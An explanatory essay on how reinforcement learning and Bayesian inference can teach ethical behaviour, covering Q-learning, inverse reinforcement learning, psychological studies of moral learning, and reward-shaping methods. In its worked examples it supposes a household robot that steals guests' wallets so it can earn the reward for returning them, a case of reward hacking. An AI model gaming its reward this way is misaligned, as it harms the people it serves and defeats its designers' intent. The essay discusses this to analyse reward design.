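# Learning ethical behaviour from reward signals and from Bayesian inference about values

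## What does it mean to learn ethics from rewards or by inference?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward and punishment. Bayesian inference is a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Psychologists have used both to explain how people acquire moral rules, and engineers have used both in trying to build machines that behave acceptably towards people. The engineering work belongs to machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) counted the papers that bring reinforcement learning into that field and found a steady rise from 2020, with the highest number in 2023, the last full year they covered.

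In both methods, the ethics comes from outside the learning algorithm, through the person who writes the reward, the people whose behaviour supplies the evidence, or the initial choice of hypotheses. A reward is a number, and the algorithm that trains a robot to return lost property would also train it to steal if stealing were rewarded. Bayes' rule moves probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted the evidence, whatever their subject.

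### A robot finds a wallet

Suppose a household robot is cleaning a living room after a dinner party and finds a guest's wallet under the sofa. The guest will come back for it. The robot can carry the wallet to the front door and wait there for the guest, or leave it under the sofa and keep cleaning.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, where the wallet is and whether the guest has left. Carrying, waiting and cleaning are actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and here the designer chose 1 for each patch of clean floor and 10 for putting the wallet into the guest's hand. A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. The states, actions and reward function, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another and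 a discount on later rewards, form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice.

The "Markov" assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how that state came about. This can matter in ethics, because past promises, gifts and thefts affect what is right to do now. If the guest said an hour ago that the wallet was a present for the householder, the right thing to do is different, though the room looks the same. Unless the designer includes the gift in the state, the robot will treat the two cases alike.

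The discount is a number γ between 0 and 1, and the robot's goal is to find the policy π that makes the expected discounted reward as large as possible:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ] = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … | π ]

E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. The long-run value of a state is this sum starting from that state, and the value of an action is the sum if the robot takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

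Suppose returning the wallet takes three steps and brings rewards of 0, 0 and 10, while three steps of cleaning bring 1, 1 and 1. With γ at 0.9, returning the wallet is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and cleaning is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the agent returns it. With γ at 0.3, returning it is worth 0.9 and cleaning is worth 1.39, so the agent leaves it under the sofa and cleans. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.39. The rewards are the same in both cases, and the agent rejects the honest act at the lower γ only because its reward comes later. Setting γ is therefore a small ethical decision, though the person who sets it may not realise this.

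A new robot has none of these values and must estimate them. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state, and after each step corrects the entry for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the entry for the best action available there. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, called the target. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. Suppose the entry for carrying the wallet to the door is 2. The robot carries it there and receives no reward, but the best entry for the new state, waiting at the door, is 5. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the prediction error is 2.5, and with α at 0.2 the old entry rises by 0.5 to 2.5.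 The estimate rises before any reward arrives because the next state's best entry is high. If the robot keeps trying every action over many dinner parties, the entry settles at 8.1, the figure worked out above.

The table contains no information about guests, ownership or loss. The entry would have risen the same way if the 10 points had been for hiding the wallet.

### Probabilities about what someone values

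Suppose now that nobody has written down any reward for wallets. The robot has watched the householder, though, and what she does is evidence of what she cares about. Take two hypotheses. One, prompt return, is that she wants guests to have their things back as soon as possible. The other, discretion, is that she would sooner keep a thing safe than bother a guest about it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E has come in:

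P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result is the posterior. P(E) is the probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose the prior probability is 0.4 that a householder cares about prompt return and 0.6 that the householder cares about discretion. A guest forgets an umbrella, and the householder runs down the street after him to return it. Someone who cares about prompt return would do this with probability 0.8, and someone who cares about discretion would do it with probability 0.2. The posterior for prompt return is therefore (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. If the same thing happened again, the posterior would rise to about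 0.91.

The 0.8 and the 0.2 are assumptions about how people with given values behave, and other assumptions would have led the robot to a different conclusion from the same observation. The list of hypotheses is also an assumption. She may have run because she wanted to speak to that particular guest again. If this possibility is outside the robot's hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which it gives any probability, then its prior probability is zero. Further observations of the same kind can't raise it, because zero times any likelihood is still zero.

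A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) combines reward-based decision-making with Bayesian inference. Part of the state is hidden, and the agent acts on its probabilities about that part, updating them as it receives observations. The hidden part may be a fact, such as who owns a wallet. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016), Abel, MacGlashan and Littman proposed that it could also be the ethical standard itself.

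### Supplying the reward, inferring it, or staying unsure

The most direct approach is for a designer to supply the reward. The agent practises in an environment, receives rewards from a reward function or from a person as it acts, and learns a policy. Often the task already has a reward, such as one for cleaning the floor, and the designer adds the ethics as a further reward or as a constraint with a penalty for breaking it. Vishwanath and colleagues found both patterns in the literature. This approach assumes that the reward function is correct. A robot that earns 10 points for each wallet it returns will earn the most by first taking wallets from guests' coats, which is an example of reward hacking.

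Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, usually demonstrations by someone whom the learner takes to be good at the task. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes the learner as starting with the optimal policy and looking for the reward that would yield it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the inferred reward to learn a policy for situations the demonstrator never faced. This approach assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal, though a real person's policy may not be.

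Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to another assumption, that the human acts as if nobody were learning from her. They put a human and a robot into a game in which both earn the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what it is. They proved that behaviour that would be optimal for the human alone is not optimal for the pair in this game. She may do better to teach the robot, for instance by carrying the umbrella past it on her way out.

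A learner can also keep the probabilities and act on all of them. The inputs are a prior over possible standards, a likelihood for each kind of evidence, and the evidence as it arrives. The output is a policy that depends on both the current probabilities and the visible situation. For example, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot holds a posterior over the human's possible goals and revises it after each human action.

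This approach overlaps with IRL, since some IRL methods are Bayesian. The important difference is how much uncertainty the robot still takes into account when it acts. After one umbrella, the robot gives prompt return a probability of 0.73. Suppose it could ring the guest at midnight about the wallet, and that the call is worth 10 if the householder cares about prompt return and −30 if she cares about discretion. Putting the wallet in a drawer until morning is worth 0 either way. A robot that acts only on the most likely hypothesis makes the call. A robot that weighs both hypotheses uses the drawer, because the call has an expected value of about −0.9. It would also have a reason to ask the householder first, which a robot lacks if it treats the matter as settled.

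### Behaviour, rule and values

If the robot returns all five hundred wallets in training, the training record establishes only that it behaved well in training. An ethical decision rule is something more, a standard that separates right from wrong actions and applies to cases the learner has not met. If all five hundred wallets were brown leather and lay on the floor, "return lost property to its owner" and "take brown leather things to the door" would have earned exactly the same reward, and more practice with similar wallets would never distinguish them. A lost ring or a guest's brown leather shoes would, because following each rule would lead to different actions.

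In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) propose treating ethics as dispositions, meaning fairly stable habits that hold up when incentives, partners or contexts change. A natural test for the robot might be to withdraw the 10 points and see whether it still returns wallets. A Q-learner that keeps learning will eventually fail, because each unrewarded return produces a negative prediction error, which lowers the estimated value of returning wallets until the robot chooses cleaning instead. If learning stops before then, the habit can persist without the reward, but that alone does not make it a habit of returning property.

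A rule can generalise to new cases and still be wrong. For example, a robot might bring every valuable item it finds to the householder, whoever owns it. Even if it applies this rule perfectly to rings, phones and unmarked envelopes, it is helping her steal if she keeps what isn't hers. To have correct values, the robot would need a standard that is itself right. Even then, it could behave badly because it was mistaken about who owned a wallet.

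Research on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, makes a similar distinction. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts moral performance, the production of acceptable outputs, with moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The philosopher Joshua May, who wrote a *Nature* paper on the subject with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that a system which predicts the right answers without responding to the relevant reasons is not competent. He and his co-authors want tests that vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details of the same question. For example, a system's verdict on a lie should change if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on Tuesday instead of Monday. The same method could test whether the robot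 responds to who owns the wallet, which is morally relevant, and ignores the wallet's colour, which is not.

May does not believe that current systems have moral competence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) contends that recent papers have overstated the evidence for poor reasoning. In its comparison, leading models listed the points that a good moral analysis of a case should cover. These lists, or rubrics, captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in rubrics written by people, and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations overall. This is decent evidence that the models can identify what matters morally in a case. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh those considerations, and weaker still that they would act on them when doing something else would bring more reward.

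### Ethical by whose standard?

We have not yet defined "right", which can mean conforming to a standard the designer chose, agreeing with what people judge or prefer, or matching the truth about morality, if there is one. For most lost wallets, the same action is right in all three senses. This changes if the householder habitually keeps the cash. A designer who rewards the robot for returning wallets intact will train it to return the money, but a robot that infers its reward function from the householder will learn to keep it. By the standard of IRL, the second robot has learned correctly, because the aim was to recover the householder's values.

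When the agent keeps probabilities, what it learns about depends on its hypotheses. The hypothesis that the householder prefers discretion is about a person, while the hypothesis that keeping the cash is wrong is a moral claim, and it is much less clear what would count as evidence for it. If the householder runs after a guest to hand over an umbrella, the agent learns something about her. It learns something about morality only if her conduct is a guide to what is right, which is a further, contestable assumption.

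People also disagree with one another. Abel and colleagues left open who should teach an ethical learner, but mentioned either a single person who takes responsibility for the agent or some combination of everyone's preferences. Tests face the same difficulty, since scoring a system against human ethicists presupposes that the ethicists are a sound benchmark. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes examining the structure of a system's judgements before anyone decides what their content should be.

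Research communities also differ over what agents should learn. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* reports that machine ethics often designs agents to fit a particular moral theory, while value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human values, does so less. Few reinforcement learning papers commit to either approach. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed did not specify who decides right and wrong. Where papers did specify this, it could be the developer, the user, an expert demonstrator or a human partner. The reviewers often had to infer the moral theory as well. They generally counted a paper as deontological (duty-based) if it encoded rules or norms and as consequentialist (judging acts by their results) if it mentioned none. They thought some examples had little to do with ethics, such as a robot chef that learned to cook meals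 its owner would like. The same technique could learn a taste for garlic or a respect for other people's property, because its mathematics does not distinguish moral values from other preferences.

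## Do people learn moral rules from reward and punishment?

People might learn to respect property through reward and punishment, much as a rat learns to press a lever. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that some moral convictions come from this kind of learning, and Molly Crockett published a very similar proposal the same year.

### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

Cushman built his account around the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people approve of flipping the switch and about 90 per cent condemn the push. Earlier theories explained this difference as a conflict between emotion and reasoning.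 Cushman objected, as Ayars recounts in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (2016), that both judgments involve emotion, because someone who favours the push wants the five to live and is not only comparing numbers.

According to Cushman, the difference lies in what the feeling attaches to. Model-free learning attaches value to acts based on how they have turned out before, as in the household robot's table of Q-values. Habits learned this way can persist after they stop being useful. For example, rats that learn to press a lever for food while hungry keep pressing it when full if a brain lesion prevents model-based learning from guiding them.

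Pushing someone, on the playground or in films, tends to end with a hurt victim or a punished culprit. The act itself therefore comes to carry a negative value, even on a bridge where it would save five lives. Model-based learning, by contrast, evaluates acts by the outcomes a causal model predicts, so it favours one death over five whether the act is pushing a person or diverting a train. Diverting a train has no similar history of harm or punishment, so little opposes that choice in the switch case.

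An invented example shows how model-based and model-free values could combine. Each death counts as −1, so the model-based value is −1 for pushing and −5 for standing by. Past experience has given pushing a model-free value of −6 and standing by a value of 0. If a person gives weight w to the model-based values and 1 − w to the model-free ones, pushing is worth −w − 6(1 − w) and standing by is worth −5w. Pushing has the higher value only when w is above 0.6. If the act is instead flipping a switch, with a model-free value of 0, it has the higher value for any positive w.

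Almost nobody has pushed a man off a bridge, so the theory works only if people learn the value of an act by watching others. Ayars considers the evidence for this tentative. People must also attach values to abstract descriptions, such as "harm a person", and not just to movements like pushing. Otherwise the theory could not explain why people would object to poisoning one man's drink to save five others.

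The most direct evidence that people value acts in this way comes from an experiment that Cushman and three colleagues published in 2012. Participants pointed a fake gun at an experimenter or smacked a baby doll against a table. They knew they were only pretending, but their blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of aversion. Performing the acts had a stronger effect than watching them. If participants had only been imagining the usual results, watching should have been about as unpleasant.

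A later questionnaire by Cushman and two other colleagues measured aversion to acts (stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife) separately from aversion to outcomes (seeing a footballer break a leg). Only aversion to acts predicted who would refuse to sacrifice one person to save several. Ayars points out that this is only a correlation. A firm rule against killing might lead someone both to condemn the sacrifice and to dislike the stage knife.

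### Disliking an act and thinking it wrong

Ayars first questions whether a dislike of this kind is a moral judgement at all. Suppose Sam has coffee at the same café every morning, until one day an armed robber threatens the customers. The prediction error is enormous, so model-free learning should make Sam strongly dislike going to cafés. Yet it would be very odd if he began to think that going to cafés was wrong, or to disapprove of people who went. The participants who smacked the doll are an even harder case for Cushman, because his own theory treats their reaction as a textbook example of a negative model-free value, but presumably none of them thought they had done anything wrong.

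Ayars suggests that people also have to recognise that an act breaks a rule. Pushing a man off a bridge breaks a rule against harming people, whereas smacking a doll does not. Aversion might still contribute, perhaps by making the breach feel serious. Ayars is open to this combination, but it makes Cushman's theory much less appealing, because Cushman had promised to explain moral judgement with mechanisms that everyone already accepts. If people also need rules, somebody has to explain whether those rules are innate or, as Bayesian accounts have it, inferred from examples.

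### Intended and foreseen harm

In an experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues, which Ayars cites, physical force made a sacrifice seem worse only when the harm was intended. Pushing the man off the footbridge uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the death on the side track in the switch case is a foreseen side effect. Many people think this difference matters morally even when the physical act is the same, as when one pilot bombs civilians deliberately and another bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die.

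Cushman's explanation is that people learn values for goals as well as for movements. Someone making a sandwich adopts the subgoal of getting cheese, which has a positive value because it has led to good sandwiches before. The subgoal "harm a person" has a negative value because adopting it has usually led to distress and reprimands, while "divert a train" has no such history.

Ayars replies that this compares the wrong things, because the person who flips the switch also knowingly harms someone. The theory must therefore explain why harm as a goal has a worse value than harm as a foreseen side effect. It could do so if model-free values attached only to goals, but Cushman and his colleagues had written that such values could attach to acts defined by their foreseen consequences. An experiment that Cushman and Adam Morris published in 2015 showed that people attach values to "getting to blue",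 whichever number they have to pick to get there. But blue was both the goal and the foreseen result, so the experiment could not show which one the values attached to.

The other possibility is that intended harm has worse consequences for the person who does it, though not for the victim, who dies in both trolley cases. People may punish intended harm more severely, but Ayars doubts that children learn this from ordinary life. A child who grabs a toy from a crowded shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, is scolded even though the breakage was only a side effect. People excuse side effects only under special conditions, including that the good outweighs the harm and that there was no other way to achieve it, and few children will have seen many such cases. Crockett explains the effect of intention differently, so this objection has less force against her account.

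### Giving people different histories

If moral judgements depend on past rewards and punishments, people with different pasts should judge differently. Ayars found little evidence that they do. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, but a survey of 8,778 people found only a slight difference between men and women on cases like the footbridge, where pushing one man to his death would save several others. Men were a little more willing to sacrifice one person. The survey also found little or no difference between cultures, religions or levels of education. Children as young as three condemn pushing the man. Pushing him with a long pole seems just as bad as using one's hands, even though it isn't a typical way of hurting people.

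A defender of the theory could reply that a little exposure is enough and that nearly everyone gets it. That may be true, but then the theory would be very hard to test by comparing existing populations. Such comparisons are also weak evidence, because boys and girls differ in other ways besides how often they have pushed someone.

An experimenter can do better by assigning the history at random. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) did this in four experiments with 2,328 participants in total, reported in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas, adapted from historical events, in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. They defined cost-benefit reasoning fairly crudely, as counting the people affected and guessing the probabilities.

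In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking the ladder to the deck. Pushing him off will probably kill him, but the passengers behind him could then escape. After choosing, participants read what happened next and rated the outcome from −100 to 100. For half of the participants, the cost-benefit choice always turned out well. In the ferry dilemma, everyone else survived if they pushed the man, and everyone drowned if they did not. For the other half, following the rule always turned out well. If they left the man alone, he soon fell off by himself and the others escaped. If they pushed him, his foot caught, the ladder fell with him and everyone drowned. In five of the dilemmas, following the rule meant acting, such as quitting a job that involved animal experiments, so participants could not do well by learning always to act or always to hold back.

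The groups diverged within thirteen choices. In the first experiment, the share of cost-benefit choices rose from 51.8 to 68.2 per cent in the group where they succeeded, and fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent in the other. Participants then completed a questionnaire about whether it is acceptable to harm some people for the greater good, and those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed were more accepting by 0.56 standard deviations. In the next two experiments, the difference was 0.42 and 0.52. A shift of half a standard deviation after less than an hour of reading stories is surprisingly large, because psychologists usually treat this questionnaire as a measure of a stable trait.

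The effect on donations was smaller. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that funds conventional medical research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's decision. The cost-benefit group gave the first charity £97.70 on average and the rule group gave it £86.73, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations that was barely significant. In the third experiment, which had more than twice as many participants and three donation decisions, the groups' donations did not differ significantly across the whole sample.

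Maier and colleagues did find an effect on donations among participants whose choices suggested that they had learned about strategies in general. In the fourth experiment, they tested only for effects of this kind, on average about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study by different researchers. The effects on donations and moral convictions appeared again, which makes it unlikely that participants were just trying to please the experimenter. But the researchers identified these learners from choices made after random assignment, and estimated that such learning was about twice as common in the cost-benefit group as in the rule group. The groups being compared therefore no longer differ only by chance, so the results for whole samples deserve more trust.

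This partly meets Ayars's demand for evidence that different histories lead to different moral views, though the evidence is stronger for choices than for judgements. When participants rated how right an act was before deciding, their ratings shifted less than their choices did. The shift in ratings was not significant in the second experiment, although an analysis across the experiments found an overall effect. Participants also started out split about evenly between the two options, which left plenty of room for change. The results do not explain why almost everyone agrees about the footbridge, as people seem to by the age of three.

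The second experiment also tested Cushman's mechanism more directly. Participants imagined acting in a play, pointing a prop revolver at another actor's face and pulling the trigger. If model-free learning had been at work, those who had seen rule-breaking end in disaster should have felt worse about this than those who had seen it succeed. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Moral convictions had changed without any detectable change in aversion, whereas Sam felt aversion without making a moral judgement. This fits Ayars's view that the two are separate. I don't think it settles the matter, because thirteen short stories may be too few to change a lifelong dislike of pointing guns at people.

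### Two ways of learning from the same outcome

Maier and colleagues think their participants were learning which way of deciding to trust. In a simple, model-free version of their model, each strategy has a Q-value that is updated much as the robot's was, except that the participant's own judgement of the outcome replaces the reward and there is no next state. In a model-based version, the learner estimates how probable a good outcome is under each strategy. In the second experiment, the model-based version was the best fit for about 79 per cent of the cost-benefit group but only 19 per cent of the rule group. Most of the rule group seemed instead to learn something about acting and refraining. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while "follow the rules" covers many rules, so a good outcome from following "do not kill" is little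 evidence about whether to trust "tell the truth".

But their experiments were not well suited to separating the two kinds of learning. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), including Cushman, adapted the two-step task, a standard method for separating them. In each of 125 rounds, 130 participants had to direct a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens. One track led to a reservoir, where an explosion would infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2 per cent of its victims. The other was closed, and a colleague was working on it. Rules against killing people and ignoring closure signs favoured the reservoir, while cost-benefit reasoning favoured the closed track, where one death was likely rather than two. In 30 per cent of rounds a computer error sent the wagon down the other track, and on either track there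 was a chance that nobody would be harmed.

The errors make it possible to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a participant chooses the reservoir, the computer sends the wagon down the closed track, and the colleague escapes. A model-free learner credits the choice of the reservoir and becomes more likely to repeat it. A model-based learner credits the closed track and becomes more likely to choose that track next time, since choosing it is the best way to get there.

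If all values start at 0, a good outcome counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the researchers' equations give a model-free value of 0.5 for choosing the reservoir and 0 for choosing the closed track. For the model-based learner, the closed track itself is now worth 0.5. Choosing the closed track leads there 70 per cent of the time, so that choice is worth 0.35, while choosing the reservoir is worth 0.15. A learner who mixes the two methods will lean towards the closed track only if the model-based weight w is above about 0.71.

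Participants showed signs of both kinds of learning. When the computer had worked properly, they repeated their choice 90.2 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 87.0 per cent after a bad one. When it had made an error, the figures were 88.6 and 88.7 per cent, as expected if the two kinds of learning had opposite effects. The average w was 0.45, and only a tenth of participants were above 0.75. The effects were small, and participants mostly repeated their choice whatever happened. Because the dilemma never changed, Tahmasebi and colleagues could not rule out that participants had learned which key to press. The task also does not address Ayars's objection about intention, because the harm is a side effect on both tracks.

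*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020), which Crockett co-wrote, provides better support for Cushman and Crockett. People relied more on model-free learning when they were learning to avoid harming someone else than when they were learning to avoid harm to themselves. Model-free signals in the thalamus and caudate, two structures deep in the brain, differed between the two cases, and how much people relied on this kind of learning for others varied with their moral judgements. But as Tahmasebi and colleagues note, the choices in this task were between things like symbols, which don't resemble moral decisions. Participants had to learn which symbol would hurt a stranger, which is different from learning that hurting strangers is wrong.

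### Learning an arbitrary rule

Feedback can also teach people a rule that has no moral point. In an experiment in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (Kusev, Martin and colleagues, 2025), participants could save only one of two groups of hostages. Each group appeared as the face of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. The two groups always had the same number of people, but one was spread over more spots, with fewer people in each. After each of 30 choices, participants were told whether they had chosen "correctly", which meant saving the group with fewer spots for some participants and the group with more spots for others. Both sets of participants learned their rule far better than chance and kept using it for 20 further choices without feedback.

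Participants probably had not learned a moral rule. They may simply have worked out what the experimenter wanted. A second experiment supports this reading, because participants tended to drop the rule they had been trained on and save more lives when that rule favoured saving the smaller number of people. Neither experiment was preregistered, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that being told "correct" a few dozen times does not easily override something people already cared about.

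### What the participants already cared about

Participants who read about the sinking ferry already believed that drowning is bad. They applied that judgement each time they rated an outcome, and their ratings were the reward from which they learned. A participant who rated the drownings as good would have learned the opposite lesson from the same stories. Maier and colleagues estimate that at most 5 per cent of participants judged acts without regard to their results, and these people would have had nothing to learn from the outcomes. The rest learned which strategy to trust to get outcomes they already wanted.

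Cushman's playground example has the same limit. A child learns not to push because the victim's distress or the teacher's anger is unpleasant, but the learning mechanism does not explain why the child finds these things unpleasant. A child who enjoyed seeing other children cry and never got caught would learn to push more.

Even what participants learned about strategies was only as reliable as the outcomes they saw. Maier and colleagues hope that learning from consequences can ground people's sense of right and wrong in what causes and relieves suffering. In their experiments, though, participants were randomly assigned to see rules succeed or fail, and people who started with similar views ended with different ones. Neither group had better evidence about real ferries. Maier and colleagues do not claim to know which strategy works better outside the laboratory, and think there is probably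 no general answer.

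## How is ethical behaviour written into a reward function?

The people who read about the sinking ferry already thought that drowning was bad. A machine starts without any such judgement, so its designer has to express the ethics in numbers. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed penalty p whenever the agent breaks a rule:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − p if action a breaks the rule in state s, and R(s, a) if it does not

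Suppose the household robot takes wallets from guests' coats to earn the 10 points for returning them. With the same figures as before, each theft is worth 8.1, against 2.71 for cleaning. If the reward function deducts 5 points for the theft on the first step, stealing is still worth 3.1, so the robot still steals. Any penalty above 5.39 makes cleaning the better choice.

A very large penalty can also deter acceptable behaviour, because the robot needs a detector to recognise theft, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose the detector also goes off for one in five of the lost wallets that the robot picks up from the floor. With a penalty of 50, picking up a lost wallet loses the robot 10 points on average and gains it only 8.1, so the robot leaves lost wallets where they are. Only a penalty between about 5.4 and 27 produces the right behaviour in both cases. The designer would have to find such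 a range for every rule, usually without knowing how much the robot could gain by breaking it or how often the detector will fail.

### Penalising what people rarely do

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to spare designers this work. They imagined a supermarket robot whose designer specifies only how to find the shopping and pay for it, and doesn't have to think about lost children or wet floors. They assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. If so, a record of people jogging, driving or wandering about contains a lot of information about ethical behaviour. Such a record is also easier to collect than demonstrations of the robot's own job, which inverse reinforcement learning would need.

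Their method, ethics shaping, estimates from the record how likely people are to take each action in each state, and compares this with the robot's current policy. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart:

D = Σₐ P_robot(a | s) × log [ P_robot(a | s) / P_people(a | s) ]

If people almost never take an action in some state and the robot is more likely to take it than they are, the robot loses reward proportional to D each time it does. If people nearly always take an action and the robot is less likely to, the robot gains reward proportional to D each time it takes it. Otherwise the reward is unchanged. The designer sets the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always" and the size of the gains and losses.

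For example, suppose people step on a square occupied by a sleeping baby 5 per cent of the time, and the robot does so 90 per cent of the time. D is about 2.4. If the robot's rate falls to 10 per cent, D is only about 0.02. The penalty for stepping on the baby is therefore not fixed, and almost disappears as the robot comes to behave like people.

Wu and Lin tried the method on three small simulated tasks. In one, a robot crosses a room of 100 squares to fetch some milk, losing a point for each step and gaining 20 for the milk. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts it, and entering any other baby's square hurts it. There are 48,620 shortest routes, which all earn the same original reward. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more of them than without it, and learned to reach the milk about as quickly. It also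 comforted more babies than the people in the record did, because it could plan a route past several of them.

In the two driving tasks, the agent hit fewer injured cats without a significant increase in collisions, and picked up more elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, though it earned slightly less reward.

The human records in these tasks were synthetic. In the milk task, the "people" were random walkers programmed to avoid quiet babies and to comfort crying ones next to them, each with a probability of 0.95. The experiments therefore show that a robot can learn a rule that researchers put into the data, but they do not test whether ordinary human conduct contains such rules, which the method assumes.

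The assumption fails where bad conduct is common or good conduct is rare. Suppose people on a busy street almost always walk past a man lying on the pavement. A robot that stops to help him more often than they do meets both conditions for a penalty, so ethics shaping would train it to walk past as well.

### Finding a large enough weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, arguing that learning from human behaviour may align an agent with human habits but does not guarantee ethical behaviour. They ask the designer to state the ethics explicitly instead, as a set of norms and a score for actions. The agent loses 1 point for breaking a norm and gains up to 1 point for a praiseworthy action, even if no norm requires it. This allows the reward to include what philosophers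 call supererogatory acts, which are good deeds that go beyond duty. Actions that are blameworthy but permitted receive no points.

In their terms, a policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much reward as possible for praiseworthy actions. The aim is to find the ethical policy that does best at the agent's ordinary task. This is a lexical ordering, so better performance at the task can never make up for worse ethical performance. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

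Standard learning algorithms need a single number, though, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add the two rewards together:

R(s, a) = R_task(s, a) + w × R_ethics(s, a)

Their method, ethical embedding, finds how large the weight w must be for every optimal policy to be ethical. Suppose an ethical policy earns 6 for the task and 10 for ethics, while its only rival earns 10 for the task and 4 for ethics. The ethical policy wins if

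6 + 10w > 10 + 4w, which means w > 2/3.

With w at 0.5, the rival wins by 12 to 11. With w at 1, the ethical policy wins by 16 to 14.

Real problems have far more than two policies, but the method can ignore most of them. It first computes the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one positive weight. As the weight rises, the best policy changes from one member of this set to the next, each more ethical than the last. The final change is from the second most ethical member to the most ethical, so comparing those two gives the required weight.

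Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on its way to work that finds its path blocked by rubbish. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which causes a delay. The norm forbids hitting the other agent, and using the bin is praiseworthy. Three policies are on the convex hull:

| Policy | Value for the task | Value for ethics | Best when w is |
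|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Obeys the norm only | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

With a weight between 5.2 and 7, the agent would stop hitting its neighbour but would not always use the bin. Above 7, it would always use the bin. A Q-learner trained with a large enough weight learned the fully ethical policy in under 1,500 attempts. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) applied the same approach to a conversational agent that surveys people while they play a game. The agent learned to ask its questions respectfully while still collecting as much information as it could, though the user was simulated.

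Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the decision process is finite and at least one ethical policy is possible. The second condition rules out true dilemmas, in which every option breaks a norm. To compute the weight, the designer must also know how each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. The proof covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour if the agent stops learning too early or cannot represent the best policy.

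The largest assumption is that the ethical reward is correct. If the designer forbids throwing rubbish at people but overlooks throwing it into their gardens, the proof still holds, and the agent may fill the gardens. The method's guarantee is useful, but it only ensures that the agent obeys the standard the designer supplies.

### When good episodes pay for bad ones

If any of these conditions fails, the weighted sum again only sets a rate of exchange between ethics and everything else. It also lets clean episodes offset bad ones, where an episode is a complete run of the task. Suppose two agents each play ten episodes and earn 35 points in every one. The first commits one violation per episode, while the second commits none in nine episodes and ten in the last. Both average 35 points and one violation per episode, so with a penalty of 1 per violation, both have an average score of 34.

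This makes sense for some limits, such as an average budget for electricity. It makes much less sense for harm, because nine harmless episodes do not help a person who is harmed in the tenth.

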